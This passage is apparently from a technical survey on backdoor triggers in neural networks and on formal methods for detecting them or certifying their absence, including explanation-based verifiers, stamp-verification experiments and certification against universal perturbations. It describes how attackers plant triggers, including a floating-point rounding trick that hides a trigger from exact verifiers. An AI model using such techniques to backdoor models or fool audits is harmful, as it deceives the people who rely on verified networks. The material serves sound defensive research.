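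If computing power is unlimited, whether the defender can reliably win depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender wins almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a class with VC dimension one million, detection is reliable only if the attacker changes far fewer than one input in a million. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from small random samples of the suspect function's outputs. These samples mostly miss the changed inputs, so a majority vote of the learned functions usually recovers the original answer.

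This strategy is efficient whenever the class is efficiently learnable. For polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when it is given the trigger input and only has to recognise it. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The same result holds for neural networks without further restrictions, since they can reproduce these circuits.

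Exact explanations would not help in that construction. The original circuit's outputs look like independent coin flips, and the attacker reverses one of them. An explanation of any decision must include nearly all the features, since varying almost any small group of them can change the decision. Because so few features can be left out, the explanation is easy to compute, and it looks the same for a clean circuit as for a tampered one.

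Decision trees are much easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues' defence runs the tree once and rejects the input if it ends at a very deep leaf. The features tested on the path form a sufficient subset, so the defence rejects inputs whose path gives an unusually long explanation. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker can change the output on fewer than one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. A random input reaches a leaf deeper than 20 less than 0.1% of the time. If the trigger x\* reached a leaf of depth 20 or less in both the original and tampered trees, the trees would disagree on every input that shares the features tested on the two paths, which is at least one in 2⁴⁰. The tampered tree must therefore almost always send x\* to a deeper leaf. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

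*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different question, whether a detector can tell if someone poisoned the training data. The detector must work against every poisoning strategy that produces sufficiently unusual examples, without being told which one the attacker chose. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, every detector does no better than a coin flip against some attacker, even when given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

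Pichler and colleagues show that, with finitely many possible inputs, detecting poisoned training data requires a minimum number of examples. For an error rate of 10%, their bound is at least 10¹¹⁶ examples for black-and-white handwritten digits and 10⁹ for a table of census data, but only about ten for a small table of flower measurements. They conclude that certifiable defences against a capable attacker are impossible in general, which goes further than their theorem. A certificate concerns what the finished network does, so its issuer doesn't need to know whether the data were poisoned. If the poisoning left no working trigger, the certificate would still be correct.

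Kaneko proves that attackers who can only poison labels can't install a trigger condition that is cryptographically hard to learn. A training procedure that installs a condition from labelled examples has learned that condition, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both models' accuracy stayed near 50%. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which the weights alone don't provide. And a contractor who controls training can tamper with the weights or random numbers instead.

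### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender can also try to make a trigger harmless without knowing whether it exists, for example by briefly retraining the network on clean data, but this can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three copies that take a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly doesn't affect the vote, so gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the weights unchanged.

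They also analyse *smoothing*, which averages a network's outputs over random noise added to the input. This prevents changes much smaller than the noise from having a large effect. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and adding more noise makes the predictions less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker can corrupt the network's answers throughout the region around a chosen input, so averaging there returns the corrupted answer.

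Their alternative is to query the network on inputs that look random and work out the desired answer from the results. Suppose a program for adding numbers on a clock face gives wrong answers on a few inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gives the wrong answer when it adds x and y directly.

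When the correct labels are close to a linear function of the data, Goldwasser and colleagues choose pairs of random points on a line through the input and extrapolate from the network's answers. The median over many pairs is safe even if the attacker chose the input. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, though the error can grow in proportion to it. They give a similar method for polynomials.

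Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It works when inputs are uniformly random and the correct labels are close to a function with a few large *Fourier coefficients*, which are the weights on products of features. The lender's rule is such a function. It equals ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3) when each feature and the decision are written as +1 or −1. The two-flag trigger reduces these four coefficients from 1/2 to 3/8 in size and adds terms involving the flags, none larger than 1/4. The method queries the suspect model to find the large terms, then re-estimates their coefficients from fresh, correctly labelled applications. Any flag terms it found get coefficients near zero, which leaves the lender's rule. The formal guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate enough, which the lender can test on a random sample.

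These methods guarantee the answers of a system built around the original network, without access to the network's weights. They don't certify the network itself, which may still contain a trigger. For security, they assume that the data's correct labels are close to a function of the right form. That is plausible for some tables of numbers, but nobody has shown it for the pixels of traffic-sign photographs.

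## Experiments that compute explanations for neural networks

Hardness proofs show that every efficient method fails on some networks, but they don't show how long it takes to explain a network trained in the ordinary way. Several groups have measured this time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs. They can compute exact explanations for very small networks, but for larger ones they limit how far each pixel may change.

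### Three white pixels that force a zero

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) computed exact explanations for a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The images are 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white. Every neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the network is equivalent to a logical formula over 256 yes/no features. The network classified 98.74% of images correctly.

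The researchers turned each neuron into a small logical circuit, connected the circuits in the same way as the neurons, and compiled the result into a *sentential decision diagram*, a circuit whose "and" and "or" gates are restricted in ways that make many hard questions easy. For example, counting the inputs that produce a given output takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. The compilation itself can take exponential time, but it succeeded for the digit network and produced a diagram with 5,900 nodes.

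For one test image of a zero, the shortest explanation consisted of three white pixels. With those three fixed, the network outputs "zero" for all 2²⁵³ settings of the other pixels. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. They also made an image that looked like a zero but was classified as a one, using an explanation that sets two pixels in the centre to white and three patches at the sides to black. They found similar results for other pairs of digits.

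Like every exact explanation, the three pixels are also a perfect trigger for the predicted class, even though nobody had tampered with this network. So for every image the network classifies as a one, changing at most three pixels is enough to switch the classification to zero.

Whether the network should fail an audit depends on the family of patterns. The network fails if the family includes every pattern of up to three pixels. If the family contains only small rectangular stamps, the network fails when the three pixels fit under one stamp. The auditor might also consider the pixels a legitimate reason for the decision. Explanations of different classes must set at least one shared pixel to opposite values, so at least one of the three white pixels lies in the patches that the explanation for the digit one sets to black. Ink there is good evidence for a zero when the only alternative is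 a one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network identifies pixels that separate the two digits in the training data but does not learn the conceptual difference between them.

The same approach can prove that some triggers are absent. The network's filters move two pixels at a time and don't extend past the edge of the image, so the last three rows and columns never affect the output. No three-by-three stamp in the bottom right corner can change a decision. The diagram also showed a block of pixels nearer the middle that have no effect, where one filter's output made no difference.

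In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. They used the diagrams to compute how many pixels must change to alter each network's decision. The average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images was 11.77 pixels for the more accurate network and 3.62 for the other. The maximum for any image was 27 and 13, respectively.

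These maximums give a certificate because a perfect trigger has to flip even the hardest image outside its target class. In the more accurate network, at least one of the two classes can't be the target of a perfect trigger with fewer than 27 pixels. But this covers only triggers that work on every possible image, including visual noise. Real test images needed an average of 4.47 changes in that network and 2.61 in the other, so a much smaller pattern might work on many of them.

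Compiling even a single neuron with 256 inputs can take on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps in the worst case. Rounding the weights makes compilation easier. A single neuron that separated zeros from ones still had an accuracy of 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. With five digits, all ten attempts to compile it ran out of memory. An explanation of a rounded network holds only for that network, so the auditor would have to insist that the contractor deploy the rounded version.

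### Faster searches within a small radius

The systems that handle larger networks compute distance-restricted explanations, whose guarantee covers only images in which no pixel changes by more than a set radius. VeriX, published in 2023, uses the deletion procedure with a verifier that checks only images within the radius. If the decision can't change when the pixel being tested varies, VeriX lets that pixel vary in all later checks.

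Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, improved this in a successor called VeriX+. It chooses a better order for testing pixels by computing, for each one, a guaranteed lower limit on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies. Pixels with the highest limits go first because they are the most likely to be irrelevant. VeriX+ also tests whole blocks of pixels, splitting a block in half only if the test fails. This takes about one and a half verifier calls per pixel instead of one if every pixel belongs in the explanation, but it saves many calls when large blocks are irrelevant. Each call checks the runner-up class first, because the call can stop once it finds any class that can overtake the prediction.

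The table gives averages for three small convolutional networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Images | Radius | VeriX explanation | VeriX time | VeriX+ explanation | VeriX+ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 0.05 | 106 pixels | 439 s | 101 pixels | 42 s |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 0.01 | 569 pixels | 1,898 s | 356 pixels | 251 s |
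| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 0.01 | 665 pixels | 1,617 s | 554 pixels | 371 s |

These averages leave out images whose decision can't change within the radius. Their explanations are empty, which is the best possible result for an auditor worried about faint patterns. Such images are rare in ordinary networks but become common after *adversarial training*, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training data. In a small digit network, the share of correctly classified images with an empty explanation rose from 4% to 52.3%, and the average size of the remaining explanations fell from 177 pixels to 128. Counting empty explanations as zero, the average fell from about 170 pixels to 61.

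Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX+ to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This one helps steer a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The explanations VeriX+ produced averaged 91 pixels and took about six minutes each to compute. But the researchers state that the method doesn't yet scale to large contemporary models.

A large explanation can be a sign that the network's decision is wrong or that the image isn't the kind it was trained to classify. In the small digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for incorrect ones. An earlier version of the work, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), combined explanation size with the network's confidence to predict whether a decision was wrong. These predictions were right 82% of the time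 for digits and 73% for traffic signs, on sets where half the decisions were wrong. When the researchers gave a digit network cropped traffic signs, a randomly chosen sign had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 98% of the time.

A stamped image, by contrast, can have an exact explanation as small as the trigger, because a perfect trigger is sufficient by itself to determine the prediction. The explanation {t1,t2} for the lender's classifier was an example. A detector that flags large explanations would miss such a trigger.

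### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing pixels separately and then freeing all those that pass would be unsound, because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the decision together. *FAME* describes a method that frees many pixels in one step by adding up their worst-case effects. For each wrong class i, it computes an upper limit on how far that class's score can rise above the predicted class's score. This limit has a starting value bᵢ for the original image, plus at most cᵢⱼ for each pixel j that varies within the radius. A set A of pixels can vary together if, for every wrong class i,

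bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, where the sum runs over the pixels j in A.

Each wrong class therefore has a budget of −bᵢ, and every freed pixel uses some of it. Suppose two wrong classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing pixel 1 uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, pixel 2 uses 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses 3 and 3. Pixels 1 and 3 can both be freed because together they use 5 and 11, which is within both budgets. Freeing pixel 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation.

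Finding the largest set that fits all the budgets is a *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. FAME instead picks pixels greedily. At each step, it finds the largest share of any one budget that each pixel would use, and picks the pixel for which that share is smallest. On the four networks in its main comparison, one greedy round produced explanations within about ten pixels of the optimum on average and ran nine to twelve times faster.

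The estimated effect of freeing each pixel is often far too pessimistic when every pixel may vary. FAME therefore assumes that only a limited number of pixels vary at once, frees the pixels it can, and repeats the calculation, accounting for those already freed. For the small digit network from the VeriX+ experiments, repeated rounds reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122 in under six seconds. Running VeriX+ on the remaining pixels reduced it to 114 and brought the total time to 34 seconds. On the same machine, VeriX+ alone took 57 seconds and left 160 pixels.

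That figure of 160 is much larger than the 101 pixels that Wu and colleagues report for the same design and radius, so comparisons are safer within one paper than between papers. FAME also doesn't always give smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone. For a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME left 333 pixels and VeriX+ left 313, although FAME was six times as fast.

*FAME* also tests a *residual network* for CIFAR-10, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers. At a radius of 2/255, exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving 548 in the explanation. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which is hard to reconcile with the 476 because the additional steps should only free more pixels.

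FAME's experiments limit how many pixels can vary at once and also keep changes within a radius of 0.05 or less, so they don't cover trigger stamps, which can change a few pixels completely.

### How timeouts enlarge explanations

FAVEX, developed by De Palma and colleagues, handles larger networks by reusing work. To prove that a decision can't change, its verifier splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are switched on. Consecutive questions differ by only one or a few pixels, so FAVEX can begin with the cases from the previous question. When looking for a change of decision, it starts from the input that has come closest to producing one so far and varies only the newly added pixels. Like VeriX+, it tests blocks of pixels, but it switches to single pixels after the first one it can't free.

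On a digit network with 100 hidden neurons and a radius of 0.2, FAVEX took 48 seconds to produce explanations of 83 pixels, while processing every pixel separately took 243 seconds. De Palma and colleagues then tried two convolutional networks, one with about 24,600 activations (the outputs of individual neurons) and one with 230,000. They allowed the verifier up to 60 seconds for each single-pixel question.

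| Activations | Images | Radius | Standard explanation | Time | Faster variant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | Digits | 0.25 | 248 of 784 pixels | 45 min | 255 pixels | 10 min |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 of 1,024 pixels | 2.5 h | 462 pixels | 19 min |
| 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 452 of 784 pixels | 4.0 h | 457 pixels | 74 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 of 1,024 pixels | 7.1 h | 733 pixels | 109 min |

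The averages are rough estimates because they come from ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. The larger network was also trained to make its robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably take longer.

In the standard runs on these networks, the verifier never found a change of decision. All 452 pixels in the average digit explanation are there because the verifier ran out of time before it could tell whether freeing each one could change the decision. FAVEX frees the easy pixels first, until the free set is so large that the verifier can't determine within the time limit whether another pixel can be added. It then keeps that pixel fixed and tries the next one. The free set hasn't changed, so the next check is about as hard and is likely to time out too. As a result, the explanation ends up containing nearly all the remaining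 pixels.

The faster variant lets unresolved pixels keep varying in later questions. This gives the verifier more ways to change the decision, so it more often finds a change, which ends the question early. For digits on the larger network, the average explanation had 207 pixels for which the verifier found a change and 249 that remained unresolved. For CIFAR-10, the averages were 467 and 266.

The 207 pixels might be a complete explanation by themselves. If all the other pixels can vary together within the radius without changing the decision, the 207 are sufficient. They are also minimal, because the verifier found that varying any one of them along with the others can change the decision. If the other pixels can't all vary together, the explanation must include some of the unresolved ones, and the verifier couldn't determine which. The guarantee therefore covers only stamps that avoid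 all 457 pixels, though a better verifier might reduce that number by more than half.

### Explanations aimed at one class

An auditor may need to rule out only one kind of mistake, such as a sticker making a network read stop signs as speed-limit signs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a system for this kind of question. The user names a dangerous class, and ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score. A binary search then finds how many pixels from the top of the ranking can vary together by a set amount without the dangerous class overtaking the original one. This takes about ten verifier calls for a 784-pixel image.

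On a digit network, ViTaX's sets averaged 121 pixels and took 12 seconds to compute, compared with 472 pixels and 700 seconds for VeriX. On a traffic-sign network, ViTaX averaged 31 pixels and 47 seconds, compared with 765 pixels and 26 minutes for VeriX.

The size of a VeriX explanation is the number of pixels that must stay fixed, while the size of a ViTaX set is the number that may vary. For digits, ViTaX proves that 121 pixels can vary without producing one particular class, as long as the other 663 don't change. VeriX fixes 472 pixels and proves that the other 312 can vary without producing any other class. A smaller ViTaX set therefore gives a weaker guarantee, though Wang and colleagues value small sets because they show where the network is vulnerable.

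An auditor could still use ViTaX to check one stamp position at a time by starting with the pixels under the stamp, instead of the most sensitive ones, and allowing those under the stamp to change completely.

### What these sizes allow an auditor to rule out

A trigger can change an image's classification only if it covers at least one pixel of every explanation of that image, so one explanation per image gives an upper bound on the success rate of stamps at each position. The table applies this bound to three-by-three stamps, treating the measured explanations as if they were exact. It assumes ten equally common classes and explanation pixels scattered at random.

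| Explanation | Share of explanations a stamp touches | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 101 of 784 pixels (VeriX+, digits) | 71% | 74% |
| 207 of 784 pixels (FAVEX, digits, if all unresolved pixels can vary) | 94% | 94% |
| 356 of 1,024 pixels (VeriX+, traffic signs) | 98% | 98% |
| 452 of 784 pixels (FAVEX, digits) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 731 of 1,024 pixels (FAVEX, CIFAR-10) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

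Even the smallest explanations in the table don't rule out a stamp that works on nearly three-quarters of images. The pixels in real explanations tend to cluster, which helps the auditor because stamps near the edge of the image miss them more often. But if 452 pixels formed a single block in the middle of a digit image, about four in five stamp positions would still touch it. The bound would not rule out stamps at those positions succeeding on every image.

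The small radii are a more basic problem. Even the largest, 0.25, excludes a white patch on a black background, so these explanations don't support the bound for ordinary stamps. Exact explanations of the same images would support it, but they would generally be even larger.

The bound would be useful if exact explanations were much smaller but still too spread out to fit under a stamp, where they could act as triggers themselves. For an explanation of 20 pixels scattered over a digit image, the bound for a three-by-three stamp would be about 29%. That might be low enough for some purposes, but the average explanations in the table all have at least five times as many pixels.

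### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that runs. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function over the real numbers, but computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

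An attacker could use this to hide a trigger. For example, one neuron could compute 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, and another could subtract the result from 1 to get a value s. Over the real numbers s is 0, but a computer that rounds and works from left to right gets 1. The attacker also adds a detector d, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a neuron that outputs d + s − 1 if this is positive and 0 if it isn't. That neuron always outputs 0 over the real numbers, but on the computer it outputs 1 whenever the trigger is present, which lets the attacker switch the network to the target class.

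A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic would prove that the trigger has no effect, and an exact explanation could leave out all of the trigger's pixels. Running the network on clean images wouldn't reveal the trigger either. An auditor might notice weights as large as 100,000,000, but an attacker could achieve the same effect with less conspicuous weights spread over several layers.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish a verifier that is sound for the network as a mathematical function from one that is sound for the deployed program. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision and order of the calculations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Carefully rounding the verifier's own calculations doesn't make it sound for the deployed program, because that program may perform its operations in a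 different order.

One remedy is to calculate the largest rounding error that any order of operations could cause, and to accept a decision only if its margin is larger than that error. This would reject the network with the hidden trigger, but it would also loosen the verifier's limits and leave more pixels in the explanations. For very small networks, Shi and colleagues' approach allows a simpler solution, in which the contractor deploys the compiled circuit itself. The circuit contains only logical operations, so it has no rounding error.

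## Experiments that verify the absence of triggers directly

The explanations that researchers have computed for image classifiers are too large, or cover too small a radius, to rule out ordinary stamps. An auditor can instead use a verifier to check for stamps directly. Pham and Sun ran the main experiment of this kind, on networks that classify handwritten digits. They checked whether any three-by-three-pixel stamp, at any position, makes the network assign nearly all images to a given target class.

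### One stamp that must work on several images

The method's core step takes a small set of images and one stamp position. The nine pixels under the stamp become variables that can take any value from black to white, and every other pixel keeps its value from the image. The verifier computes, layer by layer, limits on each neuron's value that hold for all values of the nine pixels. The stamp can work on an image only if the target class's score can exceed every other score within these limits, which gives one constraint per image. All the images get the same stamp, so the constraints share the same nine variables, and a solver checks whether any setting satisfies them all.

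If no setting does at any of the 676 positions, no stamp works on every image in the set. This verdict is sound because the limits are never too narrow. But they can be too wide, so a stamp the solver finds may fail on the real network. The program tests the stamp and, if it fails, searches for a working one by adjusting the nine pixels to raise the target's score. If the search also fails, the result for that position is "unknown".

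Certifying several images together is easier than certifying one, because the same stamp must flip all of them. Suppose the stamp is a single pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Image A is classified as the target class only if the pixel is above 0.7, and image B only if it is below 0.3. An attacker can flip either image, but no single stamp flips both. An audit based on explanations would count both images as vulnerable, so it could not rule out a trigger with a 100% success rate. The joint check proves that no stamp flips more than one of the two images, which limits the success rate to 50%.

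With one image, this is the sufficiency check for a single stamp position from earlier sections. Each further image adds a condition on the same nine pixels. If no stamp at a position works on one of the images, no stamp there works on the whole set, so the program can skip the remaining images for that position.

### From small samples to a success rate

If a stamp works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random sample with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A sound verifier can therefore certify at most 41% of such samples as safe. If it certifies clearly more than 41%, no such stamp exists.

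Pham and Sun keep drawing samples and apply a *sequential test*, which checks the evidence after each sample and stops once there is enough to support either conclusion. If the share of safe samples is too low, the program returns "unknown", since the verifier may have failed to certify some safe samples. It reports a trigger only when it finds a stamp that reaches the required success rate on the test set.

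In the worked example, a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons passed for target class 0 after 95 samples. This is the minimum the test allows, so every sample must have been safe. Class 2 took 188 samples, of which, by the test's formula, 133 were safe and 55 could not be certified by the verifier.

The table gives the minimum number of samples the test needs in each of Pham and Sun's four settings, calculated with the error rates from that example. The times are Pham and Sun's averages per target class for a network of the same size.

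| Images per sample | Success rate to rule out | Share of safe samples to exceed | Fewest samples | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 41% | 95 | 32 min |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | 150 | 47 min |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 155 | 56 min |
| 10 | 80% | 89% | 206 | 69 min |

Larger samples are more likely to be safe, but they take longer to check, and the test requires a higher share of them to be safe. With one image per sample, the test would require few safe samples but would probably find almost none, because a single image can usually be flipped by some stamp. Pham and Sun chose the sample size by trial.

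Random sampling also avoids having to decide whether some stamp content works on *every* input in a region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if the stamp's position is known and each pixel has only a few possible values. Pham and Sun ask an easier question, only about finite sets of images, and accept a small chance of error in return, although Wurm presents the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of their problem.

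### What "absence at 90%" leaves open

A network that passes at 90% may still have a stamp that works on 85% of images, or one that works on nearly every image of a single class. An attacker who cares only about stop signs could use a sticker that makes the network read all of them as speed-limit signs, and the sticker's success rate over all traffic signs would still be low. Pham and Sun propose running the test only on images of the class in question, which means repeating it for every class the auditor worries about.

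The certificate is also statistical. With their settings, the test has about a 1% chance of missing a stamp that works on at least 90.3% of images. A stamp that works on exactly 90% falls within the test's tolerance, so the test could miss it much more often.

Other kinds of trigger need different constraints. An auditor can model an irregular sticker as a larger square that contains it, which keeps the analysis sound but makes an "unknown" result more likely. For a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the auditor must know how strongly it is blended. Pham and Sun see no easy way to model triggers that imitate reflections in glass, because the constraint would have to describe where the reflection falls in each image. Rounding errors also remain a gap in the guarantee, as they do for explanations.

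### What the verifier proved

Pham and Sun first tested the core step by itself on 51 networks trained on clean digits. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, but three were convolutional and one had 1,024 neurons per layer. For each network and target class, they asked whether any single stamp works on all of the first 100 test images, excluding images the network misclassified or already assigned to the target. The verifier proved that no such stamp exists in 455 of 510 cases, including every case for the six larger networks, which took up to four hours per target class.

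This rules out only stamps that work on every image in the set. The statistical test gives a stronger guarantee but can repeat the core step hundreds of times, so Pham and Sun ran it on only six networks, none with more than 250 hidden neurons. They tested each network under four settings for each of ten target classes, which made 240 tasks. The time limit was two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five.

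Verification worked best with five images and a 90% success rate, certifying three networks for all ten target classes and a fourth for nine. When Pham and Sun lowered the success rate to 80%, every run on the fourth network reached the ten-hour limit. One of the two networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs are harder for this verifier to bound tightly, ran out of time in every setting.

Pham and Sun also checked whether the program finds triggers that do exist. They trained 45 more networks after stamping a white square in one corner of 20% of the training images, and the program recovered that exact square from 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. The other 12 had no working backdoor. Either the network assigned every image to the target class, or the square worked on fewer than 80% of images, so the search never began. The program thus found every trigger it searched for, but they gave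 it only images on which they knew the square worked, which an auditor couldn't do.

### Small changes shared by all images

Few researchers have followed Pham and Sun in certifying that a finished network has no stamp triggers. Most verifiers handle one input at a time, and *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification, omits both poisoning and robustness over the whole input space. The closest later work concerns *universal perturbations*. A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network misclassify most of the images it is added to. It may alter every pixel, but only slightly.

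In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider a single change applied to every image. For each image, they calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the margin, the correct class's lead over its rivals, as a linear function of that change. A solver then looks for the change that leaves the fewest images certifiably correct. The size of the solver's problem depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network. On one digit-recognition network with a radius of 6/255, treating each image separately certified 69% of images, and requiring the same change for all images certified 79%.

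Zeng and colleagues extend a certificate from a sample to all images by considering the change that lowers accuracy the most over the whole population. This change doesn't depend on which images the auditor draws. The sample's certificate covers every change, including this one, and its effect on a random sample is probably close to its effect on the population. With 1,000 images, they could state with 90% confidence that the digit network's accuracy stays above 84.73% under any shared change.

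The same argument reduces the number of images needed for stamps. By the earlier calculation, measuring the success rate of every stamp reliably at once takes about 13,200 images. A certificate only needs a reliable rate for the worst stamp, which takes about 1,400 images with the same five-point margin and 99.9% confidence.

The small radius again limits which triggers the certificates can reveal. Zeng and colleagues found that their certificates were much lower for a network with a planted faint trigger than for a clean one. But when the trigger was a BadNets stamp, which changes some pixels completely, the certificates of the poisoned and clean networks looked the same.

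Later verifiers tighten the limits. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) uses the shared change to narrow the limits inside the network as well as at its output. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) tracks how each neuron's value differs between two related inputs. Both could in principle make stamp verification faster, since a stamp is also a change that many images share.

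### Triggers that nobody planted

Pham and Sun's most awkward result is that their program found two working stamps in a network nobody had poisoned. The network had three layers of ten tanh neurons, and the stamps, for target classes 2 and 5, worked on at least 80% of images. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal perturbations, which ordinary training can produce, as it did the three white pixels that forced a prediction of 0.

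Zeng and colleagues count planted triggers as universal perturbations too. An attacker can train a network to respond to a chosen pattern, or search for a pattern that already works on a finished network. Because the two networks may behave in the same way and a certificate concerns only behaviour, a failed certificate is not evidence of tampering.

Honestly trained networks may also fail certification because the verifier's bounds are too loose. For a normally trained network on CIFAR-10 photographs, Zeng and colleagues could certify only 0.33% of images against universal perturbations (the same change added to every image) of up to 16/255. Yet the three attacks they tried lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.41 percentage points. Either the attacks missed much stronger universal perturbations, or the verifier's bounds were far too loose. Either way, an auditor who rejected every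 network without a strong certificate would reject this one.

Wurm suggests that false alarms can also arise because many search tools let trigger pixels take any value between 0 and 1, even if real inputs allow only 0 or 1. In Wurm's example, a value of exactly ½ switches off both the neurons that respond to a bright pixel and those that respond to a dark one, so the network appears to have a trigger that no real input could contain. This is a problem for yes/no features, but in a greyscale image a level close to ½ is available and would work, so the trigger would be real.

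A defender can reply that the certificate is a safety test, so a real trigger is reason enough to reject the network even if the contractor didn't plant it. Anyone with the weights can search for such a trigger. This reply is convincing for stamps that should not affect the decision, but weaker for patterns that carry real information. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 *should* change the classification. That line wouldn't turn most other digits into a 7, though, so requiring a high success rate excludes many of these cases.

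The reply also assumes that developers can remove unplanted triggers with acceptable trade-offs. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) found that adversarial training works better against universal perturbations than against those tailored to each image. The universal perturbations that still fooled their networks were clearly visible and showed patterns of the target scene.

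Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train networks so that a verifier can certify them. A universal perturbation has to fool the network on at least two images. Their method therefore finds a change that fools the network on each image in a small batch, then trains the network to classify each image correctly under the changes found for the others. Including an image's own change as well reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 50% and hardly improved the certificates.

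The table shows their results. Certified accuracy is the accuracy that the verifier can guarantee against the worst shared change, averaged over sets of five images.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.04% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.45% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 35.62% | 26.27% |

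For comparison, the best adversarial training against universal perturbations kept 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but the verifier could certify only 1.51%. Getting a certificate for photographs therefore reduced the network's accuracy by about a third. For digits, it barely reduced accuracy, but a change of 0.3 is still too small to cover a white stamp on a black background.

Zeng and colleagues report a much better trade-off for an older certified training method, with 98.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.66% of images certified at a radius of 16/255. Xu and Singh report 48.94% accuracy and 39.05% of images certified for the same method at half that radius. These results are hard to reconcile, and Xu and Singh's are in line with those of the other certified training methods they compare.

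### Guarantees for other kinds of defender

Unlike an auditor who receives a network from a contractor, some defenders have a trusted original to compare against. Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, consider a developer who uploads a trusted network to a cloud service and wants to know whether someone has altered it. A constraint solver looks for an input on which the original and an altered copy would give clearly different outputs, and the developer sends that input to the service. Finding an input that would expose every possible alteration is too hard, so the solver works with a typical attack, which increases some weights in the last layer and reduces others. A large difference between the service's output and the original's reveals an alteration, but Docena and colleagues acknowledge that a matching output can't fully guarantee the network's integrity.

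*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a guarantee about the detector instead. The method takes one image from each class, adds random noise many times and records the classes the network assigns. It raises an alarm if one class takes an unusually large share across all the images. It sets the alarm threshold using a few clean networks trained on the defender's own small dataset.

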